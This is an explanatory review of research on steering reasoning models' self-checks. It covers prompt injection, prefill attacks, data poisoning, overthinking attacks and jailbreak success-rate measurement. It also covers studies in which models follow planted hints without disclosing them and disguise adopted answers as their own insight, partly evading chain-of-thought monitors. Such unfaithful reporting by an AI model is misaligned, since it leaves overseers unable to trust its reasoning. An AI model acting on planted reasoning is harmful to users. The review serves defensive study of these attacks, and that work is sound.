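# Can attackers steer the reasoning a model uses to check itself?

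## What is a model doing when it checks itself, and who can reach that check?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write intermediate steps before its final answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 made the design well known, and it is now common. Developers cannot turn these steps off on several current Claude models, according to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation.

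The steps are called the chain of thought, or "the chain" for short. In much of the chain the model works out its answer, and in some of it the model checks itself, by going back over a calculation or comparing a request with the rules it should follow. This checking is the self-check, and both accuracy and safety can depend on it. But the model writes the self-check after reading other text, some of which may come from people who want the check to fail. They may want the model to approve what it should reject, reject what it should approve, or keep checking for far too long.

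### Two stages, one model

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, split the process into a reasoning stage and a response stage. In the reasoning stage the model reads an input, x, and writes the chain one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). Each token depends on x and on the chain so far. In the response stage the model writes the answer, which depends on x and the finished chain together. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, use y_cot for the chain and y_resp for the answer. In terms of probability:

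P(y_cot, y_resp | x) = P(y_cot | x) × P(y_resp | x, y_cot)

An attacker who controls part of x can influence the chain through the first factor. The chain then shapes the answer through the second factor, whether or not its reasoning is sound. The second factor is the same whether the model wrote the chain or someone else inserted it. How heavily real models rely on y_cot has to be measured, since the formula doesn't specify it.

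When a reasoning model checks itself, the same network produces the draft, the check on the draft and the answer. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, found no obvious structural difference between most reasoning models and the chat models that came before them. Developers take a finished chat model and train it further, often by rewarding it when a simple program confirms that its final answer is right.

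### Checking the sum and checking the rules

One kind of self-check concerns correctness. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) counts a sentence as a check when it sets out to confirm or refute an earlier claim, for instance by redoing a calculation, testing a result against the conditions of the problem or looking for a counterexample. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) counts backtracking separately: the model gives up on a path and returns to an earlier step. Here is an invented chain for the question of how many pencils there are in 17 boxes of 24:

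> 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 78, so the total is 418. Let me check that. 17 × 4 is 68, not 78. The total is 340 + 68, which is 408.

The other kind concerns permission. Suppose someone asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The chain, again invented, might run:

> The user wants to know which products not to combine. The rules forbid instructions for making toxic gas but allow safety warnings. A list of pairs to keep apart is a warning, so I can give it and leave out amounts and methods.

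The two passages look alike, and a model produces them in the same way, but anyone with a calculator can settle 17 × 4. For the permission check, the model has to describe the request, consult the rules and judge whether they cover it, and it does each step in prose that leaves room for argument. If hostile text leads the model to describe a dangerous request as a safety question, the model can reach the wrong verdict without making a mistake in the rest of the check. That probably makes permission checks easier to attack, although a long proof or a code review also offers plenty of places to plant an error. The risk also matters more now that some developers train models to reason about written safety rules before they answer.

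### One stream, divided by labels

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that a model receives a conversation as one continuous string of tokens, not as the separate turns a person sees in a chat window. The string holds the developer's instructions, the user's messages, any web pages or files the model has fetched, its earlier answers and its reasoning. Labels called roles divide the string into segments and mark the source of each one as the system (whoever set up the application), the user, a tool, the model's reasoning or the model's answer.

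The role of a piece of text is supposed to determine how much authority it has. The model should treat text in the user role as a request to act on, text in the tool role as outside information rather than instructions, and text in the reasoning role as conclusions it has already reached. Ye and colleagues point out that reasoning would be useless if the model had to derive all those conclusions again. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* guide for developers likewise describes different levels of priority for messages in different roles.

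In a hosted service, the provider's software adds the labels. If a user types one, the software can break it into ordinary characters, so an outsider can't normally forge a label. An outsider can still choose the words under a label, and models sometimes attribute text to the wrong source because it sounds like that source. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion.

Telephone networks once had a similar problem because they carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices. A caller who whistled the right tone could give commands to the switch, as Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts. The fix, which became standard in the 1980s, was to move the commands to a separate channel. Programmers can similarly prevent SQL injection, an attack in which hostile input runs as a command, by sending commands and data to the database separately. In *Prompt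 injection is not SQL injection*, Britain's cyber security agency, the NCSC, warns that current language models enforce no such boundary inside a prompt. "There is only ever 'next token'," an NCSC official wrote, as quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*. He thought it very possible that nobody will ever completely fix the vulnerability.

A model's self-check is part of the same stream of tokens as the rest of its context. When the model writes "the rules allow this", it computes those tokens from the ones already there, including the attacker's.

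### Who can write where

In a jailbreak, a user tries to get a model to do what its rules forbid, so the attacker and the user are the same person. In a prompt injection, they are usually different people. The attacker places hostile text in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, to change what the model does, and an innocent user then has the model read it. The NCSC's definition of prompt injection emphasizes the role of the application's developers, who combine their own instructions with untrusted content and then treat the model's response as though the two were firmly separated.

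Prefill is more direct. It is text placed at the start of a model's reasoning or answer, which the model must then continue. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) define it formally in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*. Normally the model draws its first token from a distribution that depends on x alone. With a prefill, someone else fixes the first k tokens, and the model begins at token k + 1, with both x and the fixed tokens as its context. If those tokens are in the chain, y_cot consists of the attacker's text followed by the model's continuation. The attacker can therefore write the bad reasoning directly instead of persuading the model to produce it. Prefill also has innocent uses. In 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it to developers for setting an output format or skipping a preamble.

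Access to prefill depends on who runs the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained network, so anyone can download it, control the first tokens of its response, and switch off any filters around it. Struppek and colleagues tested 50 such models and got harmful responses from all of them.

Hosted models are less open to prefilling than they were. Peng and colleagues described prefilling the chain of thought as widely supported in commercial services, but Claude 4.6 and later models reject a prefilled answer. Anthropic also attaches an encrypted signature to each block of reasoning so its servers can verify that Claude wrote it.

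Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a newer restriction on the text that comes before a block of reasoning. For accounts that developers opened on or after 31 August 2026, several recent models return an error if someone has edited the earlier messages, tools or system prompt. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the rule covers every account. Its stated purpose is to stop distillation, the training of other models on Claude's output, rather than to protect the self-check, but it also keeps people from moving a genuine piece of reasoning into a different conversation.

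The last position, furthest from any conversation, is in the training data. An attacker can poison the data by slipping in examples, sometimes to create a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. NIST, the US standards agency, lists poisoning among the attacks on generative AI, alongside evasion, privacy attacks and misuse.

| Who writes | Where the text goes | What the attacker controls | A realistic setting |
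|---|---|---|---|
| A user | The prompt, in the user role | The wording of the request and the number of tries | Someone with a chat account tries to get past a refusal |
| A third party | Retrieved content, in the tool role | One passage among much genuine text, but not the user's request | A seller hides instructions in a product page that a shopping agent will read |
| A developer or attacker with prefill access | The start of the chain or of the answer | The first tokens, which the model must continue | Someone runs a downloaded open-weight model on a rented server |
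| A poisoner | The training data | Examples the model learns from, and perhaps a trigger | A contributor alters worked solutions in a public dataset that a company later trains on |

In the notation above, the user and the third party alter x, an attacker who prefills the chain supplies part of y_cot, and a poisoner alters P, the model itself.

### What the attacker wants

Some attackers want a wrong verdict, such as a code-review agent approving a faulty patch or a screening system rejecting an honest application. The output may break no rule but still be wrong in a way that benefits the attacker.

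Other attackers want a forbidden answer, meaning content or an action that the model's rules prohibit. The usual example is dangerous instructions, but secrets count too. In one test, Wu and colleagues measured whether hostile messages could extract a secret key from a model's confidential instructions.

An attacker may also want only to waste computation. In an overthinking attack, the input makes a model reason far longer than its task needs, though the answer may still be correct. The extra reasoning costs money. Anthropic, for example, bills reasoning tokens as output even when it doesn't return their text to the customer. Operators can limit the damage with a thinking budget, the number of reasoning tokens they allow a model or tell it to use. But an operator who allows longer checks in the hope of fewer wrong verdicts also increases how much an overthinking attack can cost.

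### Counting successes

Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate: the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which the attacker gets the intended result. Attempts and test cases can give very different figures. Many benchmarks allow several attempts at each test case and count the case as a success if any one of them works. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

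1 − (1 − p)^K

If an attack has a 2% chance of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%, over 20 attempts and about 87% over 100, even though the attack itself has not improved. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) concludes that when one success is enough to count, anyone can raise a jailbreak's success rate by sampling again, so long as the model's output varies between attempts.

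Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) set out the formula in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* and acknowledge that independence is a strong assumption. If the 2% is an average over 50 requests, one of which always succeeds while the other 49 never do, twenty attempts at each still yield 2%. An adaptive attack, which the attacker revises in response to the defence, can succeed more often than the formula predicts, because later attempts may be better than earlier ones.

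Repetition does matter in practice. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat, an old and small model, 100 times each. When they counted every response that lacked stock refusal phrases, all 50 requests succeeded. When a second language model judged whether the responses were specific and convincing, half of the requests succeeded. The choice of judge can matter more than the number of tries. An attack that translated requests into less common languages scored 96.0% by the refusal-phrase method and 2.7% by the stricter one. On one of the models, many apparent successes only translated the request back into English.

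Some researchers instead count an attack as successful only if it works repeatedly. *The Great Pretender* (2026) includes the number of repeated evaluations in its definition of success. The success rate can fall sharply as that number goes from one to ten, because prompts that worked once by luck drop out. A prompt that works 80% of the time would succeed in ten evaluations in a row only about 11% of the time.

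The right way to count successes depends on the attacker's position. A reliability count suits someone who needs a prompt to work every time. The cumulative rate suits a chat user who has time to try repeatedly. With 115 queries per request and no prefill, Struppek and colleagues got at least one harmful response from an updated DeepSeek-R1 on 83% of requests. A hostile web page may get only one attempt per visit, but it stays up, and at a 2% success rate, a thousand visits by AI agents would produce about twenty successes.

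## Does the written reasoning decide the answer?

Experiments have found that models sometimes take their answer from the reasoning they write and sometimes settle on the answer first, then write reasoning that has no effect on it. The same model can do both on different tasks. An attacker who alters a reasoning step can influence the answer only when the model relies on that reasoning.

Faithfulness is the degree to which the written chain reflects what produced the answer. Researchers have no independent record of a model's internal reasoning, so they test faithfulness indirectly. In a disclosure test, they add something to the prompt that shifts the answer, then check whether the model mentions it in the chain. In an editing test, they change the chain and see whether the answer changes.

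A model can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a note beside an exam question gives the answer as C. The model never mentions the note, but makes an error in its working that leads to C. It has failed the disclosure test, yet its answer may depend entirely on the chain, and correcting the error might change it. Another model might mention the note and then answer C regardless of what else it had written. The editing test therefore measures how much the chain affects the answer, while the disclosure test indicates how likely a reader is to notice an outside influence.

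### Biased prompts and broken chains

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer. They biased prompts towards particular answers, for instance through the worked examples before a question. The model's answers followed the bias, but it gave other reasons in its chain of thought, as Lanham, Chen and colleagues recount in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023).

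Lanham and colleagues edited the written reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter chat model prompted to think step by step. They collected the model's reasoning on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, cut it off after each sentence in turn, and asked for an answer at each point. In a second experiment, another model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the chat model continued from the mistake.

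How often the chain changed the final answer varied widely between tasks. It did so less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. The model scored 96% on the easiest science questions with or without a chain, while on AQuA the chain raised its score from 28% to 43%.

A chain of thought can also change a model's answers without making them much more accurate, and an attacker only needs the answers to depend on the chain. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from China's civil service examination, the chain raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet the answers depended on it more than they did on any other task except AQuA.

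Lanham and colleagues tested whether a chain helps only because its extra tokens give the model more time to compute. They replaced the chains with rows of dots and found no gain in accuracy over answering without a chain. Paraphrased chains worked about as well as the originals, so the benefit didn't come from information hidden in the exact wording.

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that better scores with a written chain don't show whether the visible text, the added computation or the internal states that the text helps to organize are responsible. It calls for experiments that change a relevant step while holding computation fixed. That is a fair standard for a theory of how models reason, but for security it is enough to know that changing the text often changes the answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues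 (2026) inserted into three models' reasoning a reason to leave Einstein off a list of great scientists, and did the same with 49 similar lists. The models dropped the expected name in most of their responses.

### Influences that models don't mention

Chen and colleagues brought the disclosure test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added six kinds of hint, each pointing to a particular answer, to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. In tests of this kind, researchers count only the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer:

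disclosure rate = (changed answers whose chain acknowledges the hint) / (all answers the hint changed)

In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which later repeated the experiment. Reasoning chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so a long, careful-looking chain was not a sign of candour. Chen and colleagues also examined models that had been rewarded in training for exploiting hints. These models used the hints more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

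Young tested 12 open-weight models with his own versions of the six hints, all of which pointed to wrong answers. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged them in 69.7% of those cases. The rate depended heavily on the kind of hint.

| Hint | What the model saw | Disclosure rate in Young's test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | A claim that it had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
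| Sycophancy | An expert's supposed opinion | 53.9% |
| Metadata | An answer key in the tags around the question | 69.9% |
| Grader hacking | The answer an automatic grader supposedly expects | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | An answer supposedly taken from the key without permission | 79.4% |
| Visual pattern | The hinted answer always listed first | Not compared (too few cases) |

Models were most likely to acknowledge hints that involved breaking a rule. They were least likely to acknowledge a hint presented as their own earlier answer, although that hint also changed relatively few answers.

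Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young suggests this is because his hints were more explicit, his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and the hosted model may have changed. When he scored the same reasoning chains by a second method, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%. Disclosure rates are therefore hard to compare across studies, but no model in either study disclosed every influence.

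Someone who sees only the final answer learns even less. By a rough keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and zero.

### An unmentioned hint can still work through the chain

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an omission doesn't always make a chain unfaithful. A chain compresses a lot of computation into a few sentences, and it can leave out one influence while reflecting others accurately. They ran other tests on chains that had failed the disclosure test, including one that replaced the whole chain with three dots. On some models, more than half of these chains counted as faithful under the other tests.

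They also measured the route by which an unmentioned hint reached the answer. Let x be the question, x_h the question with the hint, c the chain the model writes for x, and c_h the chain it writes for x_h. If p is the probability the model gives to the hinted answer, then, averaged over questions:

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

To measure the direct effect, the researchers add the hint but keep the reasoning chain the model wrote without it. To measure the indirect effect, they remove the hint but keep the chain the model wrote under its influence. When the hint was attributed to a professor, three small chat models showed a clear indirect effect on all three question sets tested, so the hint influenced their answers through the chain even though the chain didn't mention it.

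An answer key in the metadata mostly influenced the answer directly rather than through the written reasoning, and in one reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B, the reasoning worked against that influence. Marking the answer with black squares, a subtler cue, worked mostly through the reasoning. Deleting a prompt injection from the conversation may therefore not undo its effect if the model has already reasoned under its influence and that reasoning remains.

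### When a model has to show its working

A model produces each token in a single forward pass, one trip through the layers of its network. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that this limits what a model can conceal, because if using a hint takes more computation than fits in one pass, the model has to write some of the working in its chain of thought, where an observer can read it. They tested only Google's Gemini models. Dhoot, Hao and Roe repeated the test on eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026).

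Each model received questions it could already answer correctly. A simple hint gave a wrong answer in a tag near the question, while a complex hint gave it as a small calculation the model had to work out. All eleven models chose the simple hint's answer more often than they did with no hint, and many frequently did not mention the hint in their written reasoning. The rate at which models followed the simple hint without mentioning it exceeded the no-hint baseline by 38 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and by 3 for gpt-oss-120b. With complex hints, the excess fell to 5 points for GPT-5.5 and roughly zero for most other models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints often but nearly always mentioned them.

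This is good news for people who monitor chains, with some limits. The experiment can't distinguish models that failed to decode a complex hint from models that became less willing to follow it once they had to write out the working. Which tasks require a chain also depends on the model. Most of the models tested needed one to multiply large numbers, while Opus 4.8 gained at most 12 percentage points from having one. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found monitoring failures even where the model demonstrably needed the chain to reach its answer.

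Much of what an attacker might plant is closer to the simple hint. A false fact, a forged approval or a wrong answer takes little computation to use, so a model can adopt it without writing anything that reveals this.

Dhoot and colleagues also tried the simple hint on OLMo-3, whose developers publish versions from successive stages of training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example responses, OLMo often derived the right answer, noticed that it conflicted with the planted one, and openly switched to the planted one in its written reasoning. After the next stage, which trains the model on preferred and rejected responses, it followed hints less often. But when it did follow one, it tended to rework its derivation until it reached the planted answer and then present the result as its own insight. Someone reading that reasoning would see what looks like a successful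 self-check. The experiment covers only one family of models, and the researchers don't claim that others develop in the same way.

### A clean chain is weak evidence

Most of these experiments put the hint in the user's message, but a prompt injection usually arrives in the tool role. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, compared the two positions using identical text. They asked 15 open-weight models questions on which opinions differ, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, and put clues to the user's leanings either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call.

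When an answer followed the user's leanings, the researchers checked whether the model had recorded its decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models recorded it less often when the clue to those leanings came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Models also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material, such as emails or browser history, than when they read a summary.

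These clues were harmless, and models may treat tailoring an answer to the user as too ordinary to mention. They might comment more on hostile instructions. The test was also strict, because a model that mentioned the preference still failed if it didn't say it would act on it. Still, all 15 models were least forthcoming about clues in the position that matters most in a prompt injection.

Gema and colleagues asked a second model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to read the transcripts and pick out the tailored responses. It only partly succeeded, scoring between 0.71 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Giving it the written reasoning as well as the answer raised its score by 0.01 to 0.02 when the clue was in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when the clue came from a tool. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker monitor, scored slightly higher with the reasoning in both cases. Instructing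 the tested models to attribute information to its source narrowed the difference in undisclosed influence between user messages and tool outputs for seven models and widened it for four.

Hostile text can therefore change an answer without appearing in the chain, so a clean-looking chain does not rule out an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has influenced 100 of 1,000 answers, and the model discloses such influence 25% of the time, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with hints. After an auditor sets aside the 25 chains that mention the attack, 975 clean ones remain, 75 of which belong to influenced answers. A clean chain therefore lowers the chance that an answer was influenced only from 10% to 7.7%. A clean chain would be more informative at a disclosure rate of 75%, but the chance would still be 2.7%.

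### Why difficulty matters

The limit of a single forward pass also helps to explain why the chain hardly affected the answer in some of the 2023 tests and largely determined it in others. If a model can get from the question to the answer in one pass, it doesn't need the chain and can ignore a faulty step. On a harder problem, the model has to write down intermediate results and build on them. Those results may not exist in usable form anywhere else, so if someone changes one, the model builds on the changed version.

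How difficult a question is depends on the model. Lanham and colleagues varied difficulty directly by having models add between two and sixteen numbers. Models relied less on their written reasoning for easier sums, and larger models relied on it less than smaller ones for the same sum. On seven of the eight question sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing out its reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did.

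Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measured how often altering one reasoning step leads to a wrong answer. They took chains of reasoning that had led to correct answers, changed one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. For Gemma-2-9B, a small chat model, the change led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The model's ordinary accuracy fell in the same order, from 86.5% to 74.8% to 57.9%.

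The three sets differ in more than difficulty. Jia and Mu changed numbers in the arithmetic problems but inserted misleading statements in the others. When they changed numbers in harder, multi-step arithmetic, 64.5% of the errors carried through to the answer. Within MMLU, where the format is constant, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for obscure global facts. Human annotators found that automatic scoring had exaggerated the rate for BIG-Bench Hard. In a random sample, they put it at 24% instead of 44%, which was still higher than the 15% they found for MMLU and the zero they found for GSM8K.

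A small model trained to reason, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, let far fewer errors through, with 16.8% on BIG-Bench Hard and less on the other two sets. Jia and Mu tested no model above 9 billion parameters, but their result suggests that an attacker who can alter reasoning steps would have the most influence on problems near the limit of the model's ability. People tend to have models reason at length on such problems, and may find the answers hard to check themselves.

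The prompt has some influence before the chain of reasoning begins. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity before it had written any reasoning. According to *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), these classifiers predicted whether the model would use a hint as accurately as a language model that read the entire chain. However, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) restarted models 50 times from each step of their chains and found that wrong answers were rarely fixed from the outset. A reasoning model drifted towards them gradually more often than it switched suddenly. Both findings could hold if a hint biases the model at the start and the chain then strengthens or corrects that bias. If so, an attacker could influence the answer through the prompt and at each step the model writes.

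In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that no frontier model among the 13 reasoning models tested followed instructions about how to write its chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters, more than 15.4% of the time. The test measured obedience to rules about wording and style, so it isn't evidence that outsiders can't steer the reasoning. A model that can't keep its reasoning in lowercase may still accept a false figure planted on a web page and reason from it.

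## Can a model recover from faulty reasoning planted in its chain?

A false figure planted in a model's chain of reasoning doesn't help an attacker if the model catches it a few lines later. A model recovers if it still reaches the right answer, or refuses what it should refuse, whether or not it mentions the error. Models often catch a single wrong step when they wrote the rest of the chain, but they do much worse when someone else wrote its opening.

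To measure recovery, researchers put faulty text in the chain as a prefill, let the model continue, and compare the result with an undisturbed run.

### Recognising a bad thought is easier than leaving it

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, compared how well models identify unhelpful reasoning with how well they recover from it. In one test, they showed a model a question with a piece of reasoning and asked whether the reasoning was useful. In the other, they planted the same reasoning at the start of the model's chain and had the model continue to an answer. They used four kinds of unhelpful thought. One question gives some values of a degree-5 polynomial p and asks for p(8), which is 3/56.

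| Kind of thought | What the planted reasoning does | What a model must do to spot it |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | Rambles about breaking the problem into steps | Read it |
| Irrelevant | Answers a question about photosynthesis | Glance at the question |
| Misdirecting | Works out p(6) for a polynomial of degree 3 | Compare it closely with the question |
| Incorrect | Tackles the right question and concludes 1/9 | Check the solution |

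The 2,064 questions came from five datasets: AIME 24 and MATH-500 (competition mathematics), ARC Challenge and GPQA Diamond (science), and HumanEval (programming). The main subjects were five R1-Distill models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, which DeepSeek made by training smaller models on R1's output.

When asked, most models recognised the first three kinds well, and larger models did better. The largest were nearly perfect on irrelevant thoughts. Incorrect thoughts were much harder to recognise. The models were considerably worse at judging a wrong solution than at solving the same question from scratch, which is discouraging for any self-check that works by rereading.

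All four kinds of planted thought lowered accuracy, and in the worst case a model lost 92% of its original accuracy. Irrelevant, incorrect and full-length misdirecting thoughts did the most damage. The gap between identifying a faulty thought and recovering from it was clearest for irrelevant thoughts, which the same models could identify almost every time when asked.

Larger models were no better at recovering. Yang and colleagues also planted only the first tenth of each irrelevant thought, which left the model plenty of room to change course. The smallest R1-Distill model then scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. In two other model families, s1.1 and EXAONE Deep, larger models also did no better than smaller ones, or did worse. The larger models were more likely to continue the planted line of thought.

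The researchers then read 30 successes and 30 failures of the 70B model on these fragments. In 28 of the failures, the model carried on with the foreign topic. It paused at least once to re-examine its reasoning in 29 of the 30 failures, but it checked only individual steps, without checking whether it was solving the right problem. In 16 of the successes, the model identified the mismatch in the chain, and in nine it returned to the question while writing the answer. The other five were lucky guesses.

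Adding an instruction to find and correct mistakes changed accuracy by between −5 and +2 percentage points. Ending the planted thought with a sentence in which the model appears to tell itself to reconsider raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points for incorrect and full-length misdirecting thoughts, and by 2 to 13 points for the other kinds. Even then, accuracy on the first two kinds reached at most about half that of an undisturbed run.

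Where the reminder appears may be part of the problem. According to *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026), an instruction to reconsider redirects a model's reasoning more reliably when it arrives as a new user message than when the same words appear in the model's own continuation.

### Noticing and repairing are separate problems

A model might fail to recover because it doesn't notice the fault, or because it notices and can't repair it. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) attributes failed self-correction mainly to models not noticing the fault, based on tests of four open-weight chat models. The models also struggled with repair, solving fewer than 40% of the problems even when the researchers showed them where the error was.

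Claude Opus 4.5, a more recent commercial model, moved away from planted reasoning more often than it recognised the tampering. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models about preferences with no right answer, such as whether they preferred independent or blockbuster video games, and kept the questions each model answered consistently. They then planted reasoning that leaned towards the opposite choice. Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from the planted choice 48.6% of the time. When the researchers asked it afterwards whether someone had inserted part of its earlier output, it correctly said yes in about 35% of the tampered cases and never said yes in the untampered ones.

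In 25% of trials, Opus 4.5 resisted the planted reasoning without recognising it as foreign. In another 11%, it recognised the insertion but had followed it anyway. Across models, settings and types of tampering, detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.08). Under the strongest prompting, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning, so the lower detection rate partly reflects how the researchers asked. A preference for one kind of video game is easier to abandon than a safety rule, so the 48.6% figure shouldn't be read as a forecast for harmful requests.

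Yang and colleagues gave models a harmless question, then planted one of 200 harmful requests in the model's chain, along with text written to look like the model's own thinking. In all three model families, the smallest model was the most robust. When the researchers put nearly the same text in the user's message instead, larger R1-Distill models were more robust than smaller ones. A developer who tests only user messages could therefore conclude that a larger model is safer, even though it is more vulnerable to planted reasoning.

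### Two hundred words can change a safety verdict

Peng and colleagues measured how much a model's safety changes when another model writes the start of its chain. They gave six models the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a standard test set, and used GPT-4o to judge the percentage of safe answers. They then repeated the test with the first 200 words of another model's reasoning at the start of each chain. One set of openings came from the least safe R1-Distill model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and another came from the safest, which has 32 billion.

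| Model | Safety score alone | With the least safe model's opening | Relative change | With the safest model's opening | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 14.01 | 13.31 | Its own words | 51.12 | +264.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 35.94 | 20.77 | −42.2% | 63.58 | +76.9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 57.83 | 45.05 | −22.1% | 71.24 | +23.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 67.75 | 47.59 | −29.8% | 69.33 | +2.3% |
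| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 72.20 | 35.14 | −51.3% | 74.44 | Its own words |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 95.21 | 76.68 | −19.5% | 84.35 | −11.4% |

The 7B model gave safe answers 35.94% of the time on its own. With the least safe model's opening, that rate fell by 15.17 percentage points to 20.77%, a relative drop of 42.2%. With the safest model's opening, it rose by 27.64 points to 63.58%, a relative gain of 76.9%.

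Peng and colleagues report that the unsafe openings cut the other R1-Distill models' scores by 36.4% on average, while the safe openings raised them by 91.7%. Both figures are averages of relative changes, and the second is so large mainly because the 1.5B model more than tripled a very low score. Without that model, the average gain is 34%. In percentage points, the two effects are about equal, with a loss of 21 and a gain of 20.

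Continuing from an opening written by another model seems to make a model behave more like the one that wrote it. The 1.5B and 32B models hardly changed when they continued from their own openings. Qwen3-4B, which was safer than either model that supplied the openings, became less safe with both, including the one from the "safest" R1-Distill model.

Planted reasoning can also make a model refuse requests it should answer. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, the 32B model's helpfulness score fell from 97.2 to 88.0 when it continued from Qwen3-4B's reasoning. Peng and colleagues then used such misleading openings in training, in a method they call RECAP.

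On MATH-500, openings from the 1.5B model lowered the scores of the four larger R1-Distill models by an average of 3.6 percentage points, compared with 21 on the safety test. This difference is consistent with permission checks being easier to attack than calculations, but the two results aren't directly comparable. The 1.5B model solves 78% of the mathematics problems by itself, so many of its openings were probably sound, whereas it answers only 14% of the harmful requests safely.

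### One bad step in a sound chain

By contrast, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, found that models usually recover. They started with chains in which nine open-weight reasoning models had reached correct answers. They interrupted each chain at five points, from a tenth to nine tenths of the way through, and made one of seven changes. Two changes were harmless (a correct step from another model and a paraphrase of the chain so far), two added noise (random characters and a paragraph of Wikipedia), and three were hostile (a wrong step, a false mathematical fact and the opening of an unrelated chain).

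Each model then continued from each altered chain eight times, and the researchers counted a problem as recovered if at least five of the eight answers were right. Most models recovered on close to 100% of mathematics problems, and results were similar for science and logic. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst. The two strongest stayed above 99% even after five planted wrong steps, with their own reasoning between them.

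Expressions of doubt seem to help models recover. After most of the changes, the models wrote things like "wait" and went back to the problem. Their level of doubt returned to normal within about five sentences. When a paragraph about slavery and the Civil War appeared in an algebra problem, one model remarked that this had nothing to do with a two-digit number and returned to the algebra.

Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. About 15% of sentences in ordinary chains expressed doubt. The paraphrases removed many of these, and the models continued in the more assertive style, expressing doubt in under 8% of sentences. Of the seven changes, paraphrasing also reduced accuracy most consistently, even though the text kept its meaning and contained no error. Paraphrasing apparently made the models less likely to check what came next.

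Recovery also makes the chain longer. A wrong fact lengthened QwQ-32B's chain by 18% on average, and the irrelevant Wikipedia paragraph by 167%. Averaged over all the models, that paragraph more than tripled the chain's length, though two models with increases above 600% account for much of that. One of them, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, wrote roughly five times as much even after a harmless step, so some of the extra length has little to do with repairing errors.

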